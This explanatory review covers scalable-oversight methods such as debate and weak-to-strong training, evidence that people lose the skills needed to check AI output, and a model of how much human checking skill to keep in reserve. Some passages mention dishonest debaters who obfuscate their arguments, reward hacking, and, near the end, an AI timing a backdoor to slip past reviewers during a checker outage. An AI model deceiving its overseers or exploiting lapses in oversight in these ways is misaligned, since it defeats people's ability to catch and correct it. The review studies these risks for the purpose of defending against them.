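| Decomposition | A model may help to split the task into smaller checks | Carries out the checks | Doing each check, and knowing that together they cover the task |
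| Weak-to-strong training | A strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's judgments | Supplies the judgments, or vouches for them | Being right often enough, and not wrong in a consistent way |

### Ten additions instead of a thousand

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a debate in which two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train the agents to win. Ideally, the argument narrows until it reaches a claim the judge can check.

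Suppose two models debate whether 1,024 numbers add up to 5,200. The model defending that total must give a separate total for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two add up to 5,200. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of the half totals must be wrong too, so the opposing model picks a half with a wrong total, and the first model has to split it again. After ten rounds only a single number is in dispute, so the judge can settle the debate with ten additions and one lookup instead of more than a thousand additions.

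Irving and colleagues make a similar point with complexity theory. A judge with limited time can directly check answers to problems in the class NP, which includes Sudoku. By judging a debate between two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any question in PSPACE, a class that is probably much larger.

Real arguments may not split so neatly. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes obfuscated arguments, in which the dishonest debater builds a long, complicated case that the honest one can't rebut concisely. The opponent would know that 5,200 was wrong but not which half contained the mistake. The original proposal also assumed that an honest debater could do an exponential amount of work. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed versions that need only a polynomial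 amount. This makes the honest debater's job much easier, but the judge still has to evaluate the last step correctly.

That step can require knowledge of the subject. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) includes the instructions for an AI judge of mathematical solutions, which are to ignore persuasive language and to reject any solution that relies on an advanced outside result without proving it. To apply the second rule, the judge has to decide which results count as advanced, and a human judge would need to know roughly what an undergraduate mathematics degree covers.

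### Judges who could not read the story

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate and related methods on 507 people. It used ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half the participants began with a false general belief about the subject.

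Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is not far above the 50% that people would get by guessing. When participants instead questioned a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. Voting helped more than debate. Accuracy reached 65.3% when the researchers combined several people's answers and gave confident judges more weight, though discussion among the judges added nothing.

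Judges did much better in an older experiment, where they could rely on verified quotations. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked people hard questions about short stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, could reveal short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after talking to one adviser. The judge had ended the debate too early in a third of the mistakes, and the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46%, so a good judge also depends on a skilled honest debater. When GPT-4 took the debaters' place, debate was no better than a single adviser.

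How much debate helps seems to depend a lot on whether the judge can read the source. In an earlier study with the same kind of story, judges could read the text for a limited time, and short debates did not help them. Carro and colleagues also cite work in which debate did not consistently help when debaters had no information that the judge lacked. Judges who can read the source already have another way to find the answer, so debate has less to add.

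A general ability to judge arguments should include resistance to rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave 369 people AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon or fallacious reasoning. The manipulation moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The researchers kept only manipulations that swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates.

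Only 30% of participants could identify which side had used the manipulative style, and those who could were less likely to choose that side. Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Attention to evidence may have helped them, or better judges may have been more likely to mention it. Participants were also right more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63% against 41%). But each of the four stories always used the same speaking order, so differences between the stories may explain some of this gap.

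Weaker judges may need a method other than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers work through their disagreements together instead of arguing. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average, but stronger judges did slightly worse. All of these judges were AI models, so the result is only weak evidence about human judges.

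### Quotations helped, verdicts misled

When an AI critic gives its reasons and a verdict, people can easily agree without checking. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Human-AI Complementarity* with a fact-checking task. Participants and an AI checker both judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The checker was right 87.7% of the time, and individual participants were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, a majority vote of participants was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the checker.

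The researchers then tried nine kinds of AI help on these difficult sentences. Only one significantly improved people's overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed them search results and selected quotations without the checker's reasoning or verdict. When participants also saw the reasoning and verdict, they did very well if the checker was right, but worse than people working alone if it was wrong. Short arguments for both answers neither helped nor hurt.

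Later, when the participants had more practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the fullest form of help, which included the checker's verdict and confidence, made people less accurate than working alone. So even carefully tested help may need testing again as the judges improve.

Experts miss errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI assessments of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the assessments. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. Experts can also recognise a bad assessment without acting on it. Those in the study seldom changed their own scores, and did so almost as often after a correct assessment (17%) as after an incorrect one (21%).

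A shared critique may also reduce the variety of human opinion. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four reviewers used the same AI-written critique of a conference paper. They scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are far too few to show that the critique narrowed the range of scores. But if it did, a reviewer with an unusual and correct concern would be less likely to mention it.

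### Who knows that the list is complete?

Breaking a task into parts works best when the parts are already settled. A court can give a default judgment against someone who never responded to a lawsuit, but it should first check that the claim meets certain requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that an AI assistant helped people check these requirements more accurately and quickly. Users sometimes relied on it too much, but still caught most of its mistakes. They had to find particular facts in the documents, but they didn't have to work out which facts should matter to a court.

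In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a harder case, in which an AI also suggested what to check. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and could spend about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of things to look up. For a translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", for example, the list included two Lojban verbs, one of which meant "scream".

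The lists did not help. People who had them scored 73%, and people who saw only GPT-4's answer scored 74%. Experts later judged that only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, but participants had no good way to tell which. The participants' own research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers suspect that people took support for any part of an answer as support for its conclusion.

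Another ten people worked without any AI and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. With so few people this could be luck, but it suggests the choice of judge may matter more than a modest amount of help.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) assumes the judge may carry out a check incorrectly. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the judge makes a mistake in doing the check. If these rates are at most 20% and 10%, a false claim survives one check at most 30% of the time and three independent checks at most 2.7% of the time. But a judge who misunderstands a legal term will probably misunderstand it in all three checks. And if nobody listed the necessary check, the judge can do every other check perfectly and still miss the error.

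### A student that outgrows its teacher

Weak-to-strong training requires the least from the judge when judging. A weaker supervisor (a person or a small model) labels many answers as right or wrong, and a stronger model learns from the labels. According to *DC-W2S* (2026), experiments since 2023 have shown that the strong model can outperform its supervisor because it already represents the subject better.

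Suppose a supervisor marks one answer in five incorrectly, at random. The strong model may learn the pattern behind the other four and ignore the mistakes. But if the supervisor always approves confident answers, the mistakes also follow a pattern, and the model can learn that instead. *Trust Functions* (2026) warns that supervisors' errors often have a larger effect when conditions change. Its method trains a separate program to predict which labels are correct, then trains the strong model only on those.

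People can use the other methods to improve the labels. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), weaker AI judges assess a stronger model's answers after a debate. The paper also cites an earlier comparison of four oversight games. Debate did best at a given gap in ability, but all four succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

Some expertise is still necessary. To find out whether the strong model has learned the truth or the supervisor's habits, someone needs answers known to be right. Experimenters have these answers, but people who supervise new research usually don't.

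### Reviewing code that somebody else's agent wrote

Programmers already face these problems daily. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, most of them very experienced, in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at the researchers' company. The developers set limits on what an agent could do, planned the work with it, sometimes watched it, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched closely, partly because they had split the work into small tasks they could test separately. Agents can now take on much longer tasks, so this approach may no longer be enough.

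The developers also took shortcuts when they reviewed code. Some treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, or passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Many skimmed, and developers tended to trust the agent when they didn't know a language or library. One had shipped a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that each "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same task and felt more confident if they agreed, although both could easily make the same mistake.

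The researchers reasonably call these shortcuts necessary adaptations, since nobody can study everything an agent produces. But developers who trust the agent more in an unfamiliar language check least where they are least likely to spot a mistake they aren't looking for. One developer instead read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on that developer's exact knowledge of the code when making decisions.

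Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that programmers need to understand a system better when they use AI than when they don't. A programmer who tries to change unfamiliar code by hand usually gets stuck until they understand it, but a reviewer can approve an AI's change without understanding it. Spinellis bases this argument on general psychological research about how badly people judge their own knowledge, not on an experiment with code reviewers, though it does fit the case of the developer who shipped the Go feature.

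AI reviewers can help, but what they are asked to find affects which faults people see. Trębacz explains that GPT-5 gives a long list with many false alarms when asked for every possible problem. When asked only for serious bugs, it raises fewer false alarms but misses more real faults. Developers have little patience for false alarms, so a company has good reason to choose the shorter list. The human reviewer then needs to know enough to notice what is missing from it.

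### The objection that nobody makes

Supporters of these methods hope that judges will need only a general ability to weigh arguments. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study usually found the right answer without having read the stories. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) states the goal openly. Its preferred kind of experiment, called sandwiching, has non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts check the results only at the end. If a method works well enough, people could eventually do without the experts.

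The researchers' own first test looked encouraging. People who chatted with an AI assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points, and beat their own unaided scores by up to 36 points. But each of the two groups had only five people, and the researchers left out the best performer in each because that person already knew too much to count as a non-expert.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, participants who talked to the assistant for longer were less likely to be right. Part of the participants' success may have come simply from answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the AI when they didn't. This strategy works only while people know things that the AI does not.

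In a new experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions outside their knowledge. After talking to the AI, people were right 71% of the time, while the AI alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better to accept its answers. Their scores were only weakly related to tests of numeracy and logical reasoning, though each person answered just four questions, so this is a rough measure. Some people did show the general skill that supporters of scalable oversight hope for. In 40 conversations, they reached the right answer after the AI had first given a wrong one, by catching the AI in contradictions or piecing together what it told them. A consistently wrong model would be much harder to catch this way.

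Others argue that judges need to know the subject because the AI may never mention the real problem. Two studies of AI judges support this. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked leading models to compare pairs of machine-learning research plans that differed by one planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws and favoured detailed, conventional plans even when those details contained the flaw.

*CoworkerBench* (2026) asked AI judges to assess office work done by AI agents. Without a checklist, the judges recognised failed work 82% of the time when it failed at least four checks, but only 32% when it failed one. Each judge also caught failures by its own model 24 to 33 percentage points less often than failures by other models. With a checklist, the benchmark's main judge agreed with a human reviewer more often than two human reviewers agreed with each other. So AI can do much of the checking once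 somebody knows what belongs on the checklist.

Most of the experiments with human judges can't settle this dispute, because the judges choose between two answers, one of which is correct, and in a debate someone always argues for the correct one. The judges never have to notice something that both sides overlooked. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, both debaters were also copies of the same model, which would be a serious weakness if they had to find an unknown fault. To test the need for expertise more directly, researchers could plant a fault that neither debater mentions, and compare judges who know the subject with judges who are only good at following arguments.

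## Does working with AI weaken the skills needed to check it?

People usually learn to notice what an argument leaves out by doing similar work themselves, and AI now does much of that work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a comparable problem in industrial control rooms in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Engineers automate a process partly because people make mistakes, but they still expect people to take over when the machine fails. Operators who no longer run the process get out of practice and lose track of what it is doing. Machines also tend to fail in unusual conditions, so the operators need more skill than before to take over, even though their skills have declined.

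Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and that the next generation would not have those manual skills. Many people who review AI-written code today also learned to program before AI could do it for them.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". The evidence for this varies in strength, partly because researchers use "deskilling" for several different problems.

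### Faded, never learned, or not used

A programmer may miss a bug because they are out of practice, or because they started out with AI and never learned to debug. Or they may be able to find the bug but accept the AI's claim that the code is fine. These problems need different remedies, since more practice won't help someone who has the skill but doesn't use it.

| Problem | What a test without AI would show | Likely remedy |
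|---|---|---|
| The skill has faded | The person does worse than they used to | Regular practice without AI |
| The skill never formed | The person does badly and always has | Training in which learners solve problems themselves |
| The person defers to the AI | The person does well alone, but worse when an AI gives them a wrong answer | Asking for their judgment before they see the AI's |

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, also describe a separate case in which experts still have the skill but haven't been following the situation. Bainbridge was mainly concerned with people who take over from a failed machine, who at least know that something is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* treats noticing a system's errors as a separate and more demanding task. A code reviewer, for example, has to notice a fault while everything seems to be working.

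### The days without AI

The best-known evidence that skills fade comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marked possible growths on the doctor's screen and was switched on some days and off on others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

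The researchers compared only procedures done without AI. In the three months before the system arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, which is lower than the original 28.4%, but the difference could be chance.

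However, Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers did not record. The number of advanced adenomas, the ones that matter most, hardly changed per procedure, but these are rare enough that the study could easily have missed a difference.

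Doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience are also unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the AI made them less motivated and less focused. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when a similar system was on. In a letter to the journal under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors with a reliable detector may spend less effort on spotting growths and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. That shift is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. In their reply, Budzyń and two colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for better trials.

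A newer trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of procedures in which they found a growth they judged to be at least 5 mm across.

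| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results differed significantly before and after AI. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

The Norwegian trial could have missed a small loss, but probably not one as large as in Poland. The Polish doctors' odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 31%. The confidence intervals in Norway allow for a fall of at most 24% among experienced doctors and 21% among the others, though the two studies counted different growths. The less experienced doctors also had well over a year of extra practice by the end, which could have hidden some loss. Pedersen and colleagues point out the same problem in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues,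 which also found no decline without AI.

Both trials' findings may be correct. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers tested them again, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the Polish doctors' loss of skill might disappear once they stop using AI. That would reassure hospitals preparing for a long AI outage, but it would be less reassuring for people who check AI output, because they usually work with AI every day.

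### What pilots and accountants forgot

Aviation has a longer record with automation. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking their position without a map display, choosing the next navigation step, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Losing that last skill is worrying because recognising a failed instrument is very close to checking a machine's output.

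Manual flying skills can fade too. In a 2016 study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann, 126 randomly selected airline pilots each flew a precision approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or the time since flight school. The study was observational, so pilots who flew by hand more often may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that long experience does not fully make up for a lack of recent practice. Gan and Gan also cite a 1998 review which found that skills that depend on thinking and accuracy fade faster without use than physical skills do.

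Unlike pilots, many office workers don't have to pass regular tests. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied an accounting firm whose staff had relied for more than a decade on an automated system that did not use AI. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* recounts that when the firm stopped using the system, the accountants found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. In their 2023 paper on the case, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which staff who relied on the software paid less attention to what it was doing and assessed its output less, which made them rely on it more. Neither the workers nor their managers recognised the loss of skill while the software was in use.

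This is a single case, but it shows why asking people whether their skills have faded isn't enough. In a survey of US health workers reported by Scientific American, 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Such a survey measures worry, and the accountants would presumably have reported very little.

### Learning a library with help

The evidence on skills that never form is more direct, because researchers can randomly choose who learns with AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, which none of them had used before. One task was to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran. All the developers had instructions and could search the web, and half could also ask an AI assistant that could write the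 whole solution. They then took a quiz without AI.

The developers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those who didn't averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging and narrowest on questions about reading code. The researchers did not plan this comparison in advance, so it needs confirmation, but it is plausible because the developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them to debug. The AI group gained little in return, since it was not significantly faster on average, though everyone in it finished both tasks and four of the 26 developers without AI did not.

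Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
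| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The people who relied on the AI to debug took the longest and learned the least. Those who asked it only about concepts did about as well as the group without AI. But people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or able and would have scored well anyway. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) also cautions that these groups are small and that Shen and Tamkin did not formally test the differences between them.

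The experiment lasted about an hour and used a chat assistant that is now old. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, which don't require people to spend time working out what to ask. That seems likely, but their experiment didn't test it. In the first of their early trials, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite explicit warnings. Employers who ask staff to practise without AI may have the same problem.

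*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar result from 55 people. Those with AI scored higher than the others on the coding work (0.89 out of 1, against 0.69) but lower on a quiz about it straight afterwards (0.41 against 0.53). The difference persisted in a later quiz. By then, 41% of the AI group could not recall a single line of their code, compared with 4% of the others. The quiz scores are more worrying than the failures of recall, because a programmer who forgets a line can look at it again and may still be able to find a fault in it.

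None of these studies followed people for years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that trials can measure how people form skills but not on a large scale, whereas data on everyday AI use covers many people but doesn't show what they have learned. In the existing data it analyzed, students did much better on assignments when AI was available than in supervised exams without it, but this was inconclusive because assignments and exams differ in many other ways.

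### Tools that make people do the work

The same AI can help or hinder learning, depending on what it leaves for the learner to do. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which 95 undergraduates with no background in construction reviewed material on construction engineering. One group had only lecture slides, another could also use an AI assistant freely, and a third had the assistant and a structured way of asking it questions. In a later test without AI, the structured-question group scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than the slides-only group, a large difference. Free use of the assistant made almost no difference (0.09).

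This result is good evidence that AI does not necessarily prevent learning. Even students who used AI freely showed no measurable harm, perhaps because they were studying and had no task to hand over to it.

Tools can also build in the work people need to do to learn. *AI Cosmos* (2026) introduces a learning system and tests it in a randomized trial of 54 people, who used the system, an ordinary AI assistant, or an AI teacher. The system used the same model as the AI teacher but gave learners a place to write, run and debug code. Its users improved most, whether they had started with little knowledge or a lot. But every group used AI, so the trial doesn't show whether people would have learned more without it.

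Both trials tested whether people learned the material. Anyone training code reviewers would also need to test whether the reviewers could find planted faults, including in code that an AI had described as correct.

### Skilled and still misled

Deference, which psychologists call automation bias, is the best-documented of the three problems and long predates today's AI. People miss problems that an automated aid fails to flag, and they follow its incorrect advice. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which found that experts do this too and that training and instructions had not prevented it.

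Newer medical studies show largely similar results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments in which doctors' accuracy in reading medical images fell sharply when the AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another trial, wrong advice from a language model misled even physicians trained to use AI. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, fact-checkers who saw a mistaken AI verdict likewise did worse than people working alone.

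People can also trust AI too little. In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Warning those physicians to be more sceptical might have lowered their scores. Sánchez proposes instead that people form their own view first and then investigate any disagreement with the AI, but says nobody has properly tested this.

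AI can also improve results even if it encourages some deference. In a Swedish breast screening trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44% less reading to do. The number of cancers that appeared between screenings was no higher, so the lighter workload does not seem to have caused more missed cancers. A hospital could reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill in exchange for these results. But the trial compared results with and without AI help, so it can't show how well the radiologists would find cancers that the AI missed.

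### Twice the code, the same share reversed

If AI were quickly making programmers worse at checking code, companies that use it heavily might release more bad code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of this at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes. By April 2026 the number of changes per developer had roughly doubled, and the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written.

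The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same codebase. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is the strongest evidence here for optimism because it comes from more than two years of real work.

But developers reverse a change only if someone notices a fault, traces it to that change, and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. If people become worse at noticing faults, the share of changes that get reversed can stay the same while quality falls. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes, 40 of them faulty, and its developers catch and reverse half of the faulty ones. They have reversed 20 changes, or 2% of the total. If the company then makes 2,000 changes, 160 of them faulty, and developers catch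 and reverse only a quarter of those, they have reversed 40, which is still 2%. But the number of faulty changes left in the product has risen from 20 in the first batch to 120 in the second.

These numbers are invented, and nothing in the study suggests that this happened. But He et al. say their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The measures are especially likely to miss faults without obvious symptoms, such as Heartbleed or Microsoft's missing password erasure. The company may also have applied its AI label more often to safer changes.

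The study measured how much the developers practised checking, but it didn't test their skills. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes as before, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment.

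Other companies show a similar trend. Bodkin and colleagues examined public code from 224 organisations, comparing the number of comments human reviewers wrote per line in June 2026 with the rate for all changes in early 2024. The rate had fallen to 36% of the earlier level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for changes with no detectable AI use. AI authorship therefore can't be the whole explanation, although some of the second group may have involved undetected AI.

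Code review is also one of the main ways programmers learn how a system works, so reviewers who comment less may be learning less. But they could still be reading carefully without leaving a record. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written changes in popular open-source projects, but notes that maintainers may have inspected some of them anyway.

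## How much checking skill must be held in reserve, and how can it be kept?

If a company's reviewers approve most AI-written changes without comment, its records don't show whether they could still catch a serious fault if the AI reviewer failed. Gan and Gan, an economist and a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, propose a way to measure this ability and work out how much of it an organisation needs. They deliberately consider only cases where people have to detect a specified kind of error and know that their usual automated checker has stopped working.

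### Two overlapping curves

A reviewer might score every proposed code change by how suspicious it looks. Faulty changes tend to score higher than sound ones, but the scores overlap, so wherever the reviewer sets the cutoff, they will miss some faulty changes and reject some sound ones. The share of faulty changes they catch is the hit rate, and the share of sound changes they reject is the false-alarm rate. Both matter, because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect hit rate but would also reject every sound change.

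Psychologists combine the two rates in a measure called d′ ("d prime"). They assume that the scores for sound and faulty changes form two bell curves of equal width, and d′ is the distance between the centres in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. For example, z(95%) is 1.645, because 95% of the curve lies below a point 1.645 standard deviations above its centre.

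Say a company wants its reviewers to catch 90% of faulty changes while rejecting only 5% of sound ones. The 5% limit puts the dividing line 1.645 standard deviations above the centre of the curve for sound changes. To catch 90% of the faulty ones, the line must also be 1.282 standard deviations below the centre of their curve. The two centres must therefore be about 2.93 standard deviations apart (1.645 + 1.282).

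Evidence from independent sources adds up in d′ squared. If four equally good reviewers score a change separately and average their scores, their random errors partly cancel, and the average varies half as much as a single score. This doubles d′, so d′² is four times as large, one share for each reviewer. A person and an automated checker add up in the same way if their errors are independent and somebody gives each the right weight:

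total d′² = baseline + trained skill + checker

The baseline is what people can do without training in this task. In Gan and Gan's example it is a d′² of 0.25, enough to catch only about 13% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate. The 90% target needs a d′² of about 8.56, so if the checker is unavailable, trained skill has to supply the other 8.31.

One of the paper's example organisations has a trained skill of only 2.46. Its people catch 50% of errors on their own and 91.1% with a checker that adds 6.25. A manager who tested them only with the checker on would conclude they had met the target.

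### The better the checker, the less people practise

Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checkers. Each chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total cost, including the full harm from errors it misses. Practice is expensive because people work more slowly than AI. Each organisation knows that its checker will be unavailable about 20% of the time.

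| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Trained skill | Errors caught with checker | When checker first fails | One period later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 71.5% |

These results come from a simulation with invented settings, and a "period" has no particular length. The percentages matter less than the reason the best checker leaves the weakest reserve.

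Extra skill adds little when the checker already catches nearly everything. By the formula above, training that raises a reviewer's skill from 1 to 2 raises detection from about 59% to 68% with the weakest checker, but only from 99.4% to 99.6% with the strongest. The same training would help much more during an outage, raising detection from about 30% to 44%. But outages are uncommon, so the organisation with the strongest checker gives up routine practice and keeps only a little cheap training.

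Over a long simulated history, the organisation with the strongest checker does better on average, missing 8.8% of errors compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. During outages, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other.

The trade-off looks much worse if someone can choose when errors occur. An AI system trying to get a backdoor past its reviewers could wait for an outage to start, when the organisation with the strongest checker misses 78.5% of errors. Researchers in AI control, who design safeguards against models that may be trying to cause harm, have often assumed that a human audit always reveals an attack. Gan and Gan point out that safeguards relying on human audits can weaken as the auditors' skills fade, even if the number of audits stays the same.

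A better checker can sometimes make human skill more valuable. Some tools are most useful to experts, such as a debugger that displays machine code. Extra skill can also become more valuable as a weak checker improves if the organisation tolerates very few false alarms (less than about 2.3%), because reviewers then need a lot of evidence before they reject anything. This second effect can't occur if untrained people using the checker already catch at least half of the errors.

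We would also have little to worry about if people kept their skills for years without practice, or if short exercises could replace routine work. The colonoscopy and pilot studies don't settle how fast people lose the skills they need for checking, and nobody seems to have measured this for code review.

### When retraining comes too late

The recovery in the last columns of the table is probably too fast for difficult work, because the simulation lets training take effect in the very next period. Gan and Gan give a separate example in which it takes four. A team needs a skill of 1 and loses 10% of its skill each period. If it has exactly 1 when the checker fails, it falls to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729 before any new training can help. To have enough skill throughout, it has to start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372. More generally:

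starting skill ≥ required skill ÷ qᴸ⁻¹

Here q is the share of skill that survives each period, and L is the number of periods before new training takes effect. Forgetting and staff departures both lower q.

With these numbers, a team has to start with a skill of about 11.4 instead of 8.31 to keep catching 90% of errors. It would catch about 96% at the beginning of the outage. A team that started at exactly 90% would catch only about 81% by the fourth period.

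A smaller reserve is enough if the outage is short, trainees are about to qualify, or the team can quickly bring in experts from elsewhere. People may also regain skill by checking everything by hand during the outage. That seems plausible for routine faults, but less so for rare ones, which might not come up.

A checker's average availability is a poor guide to the reserve a team needs. A checker that fails one day in five and one that fails one year in five are both available 80% of the time. The team might be able to train people in time to help during a year-long failure, but not during a one-day failure.

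### Shifts, landings and a missing measurement

Some industries already require people to practise. The US regulation *Operators' Licenses* (eCFR) requires nuclear power plant operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter in a licensed role. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before returning. Operators must also pass a written examination and an annual operating test.

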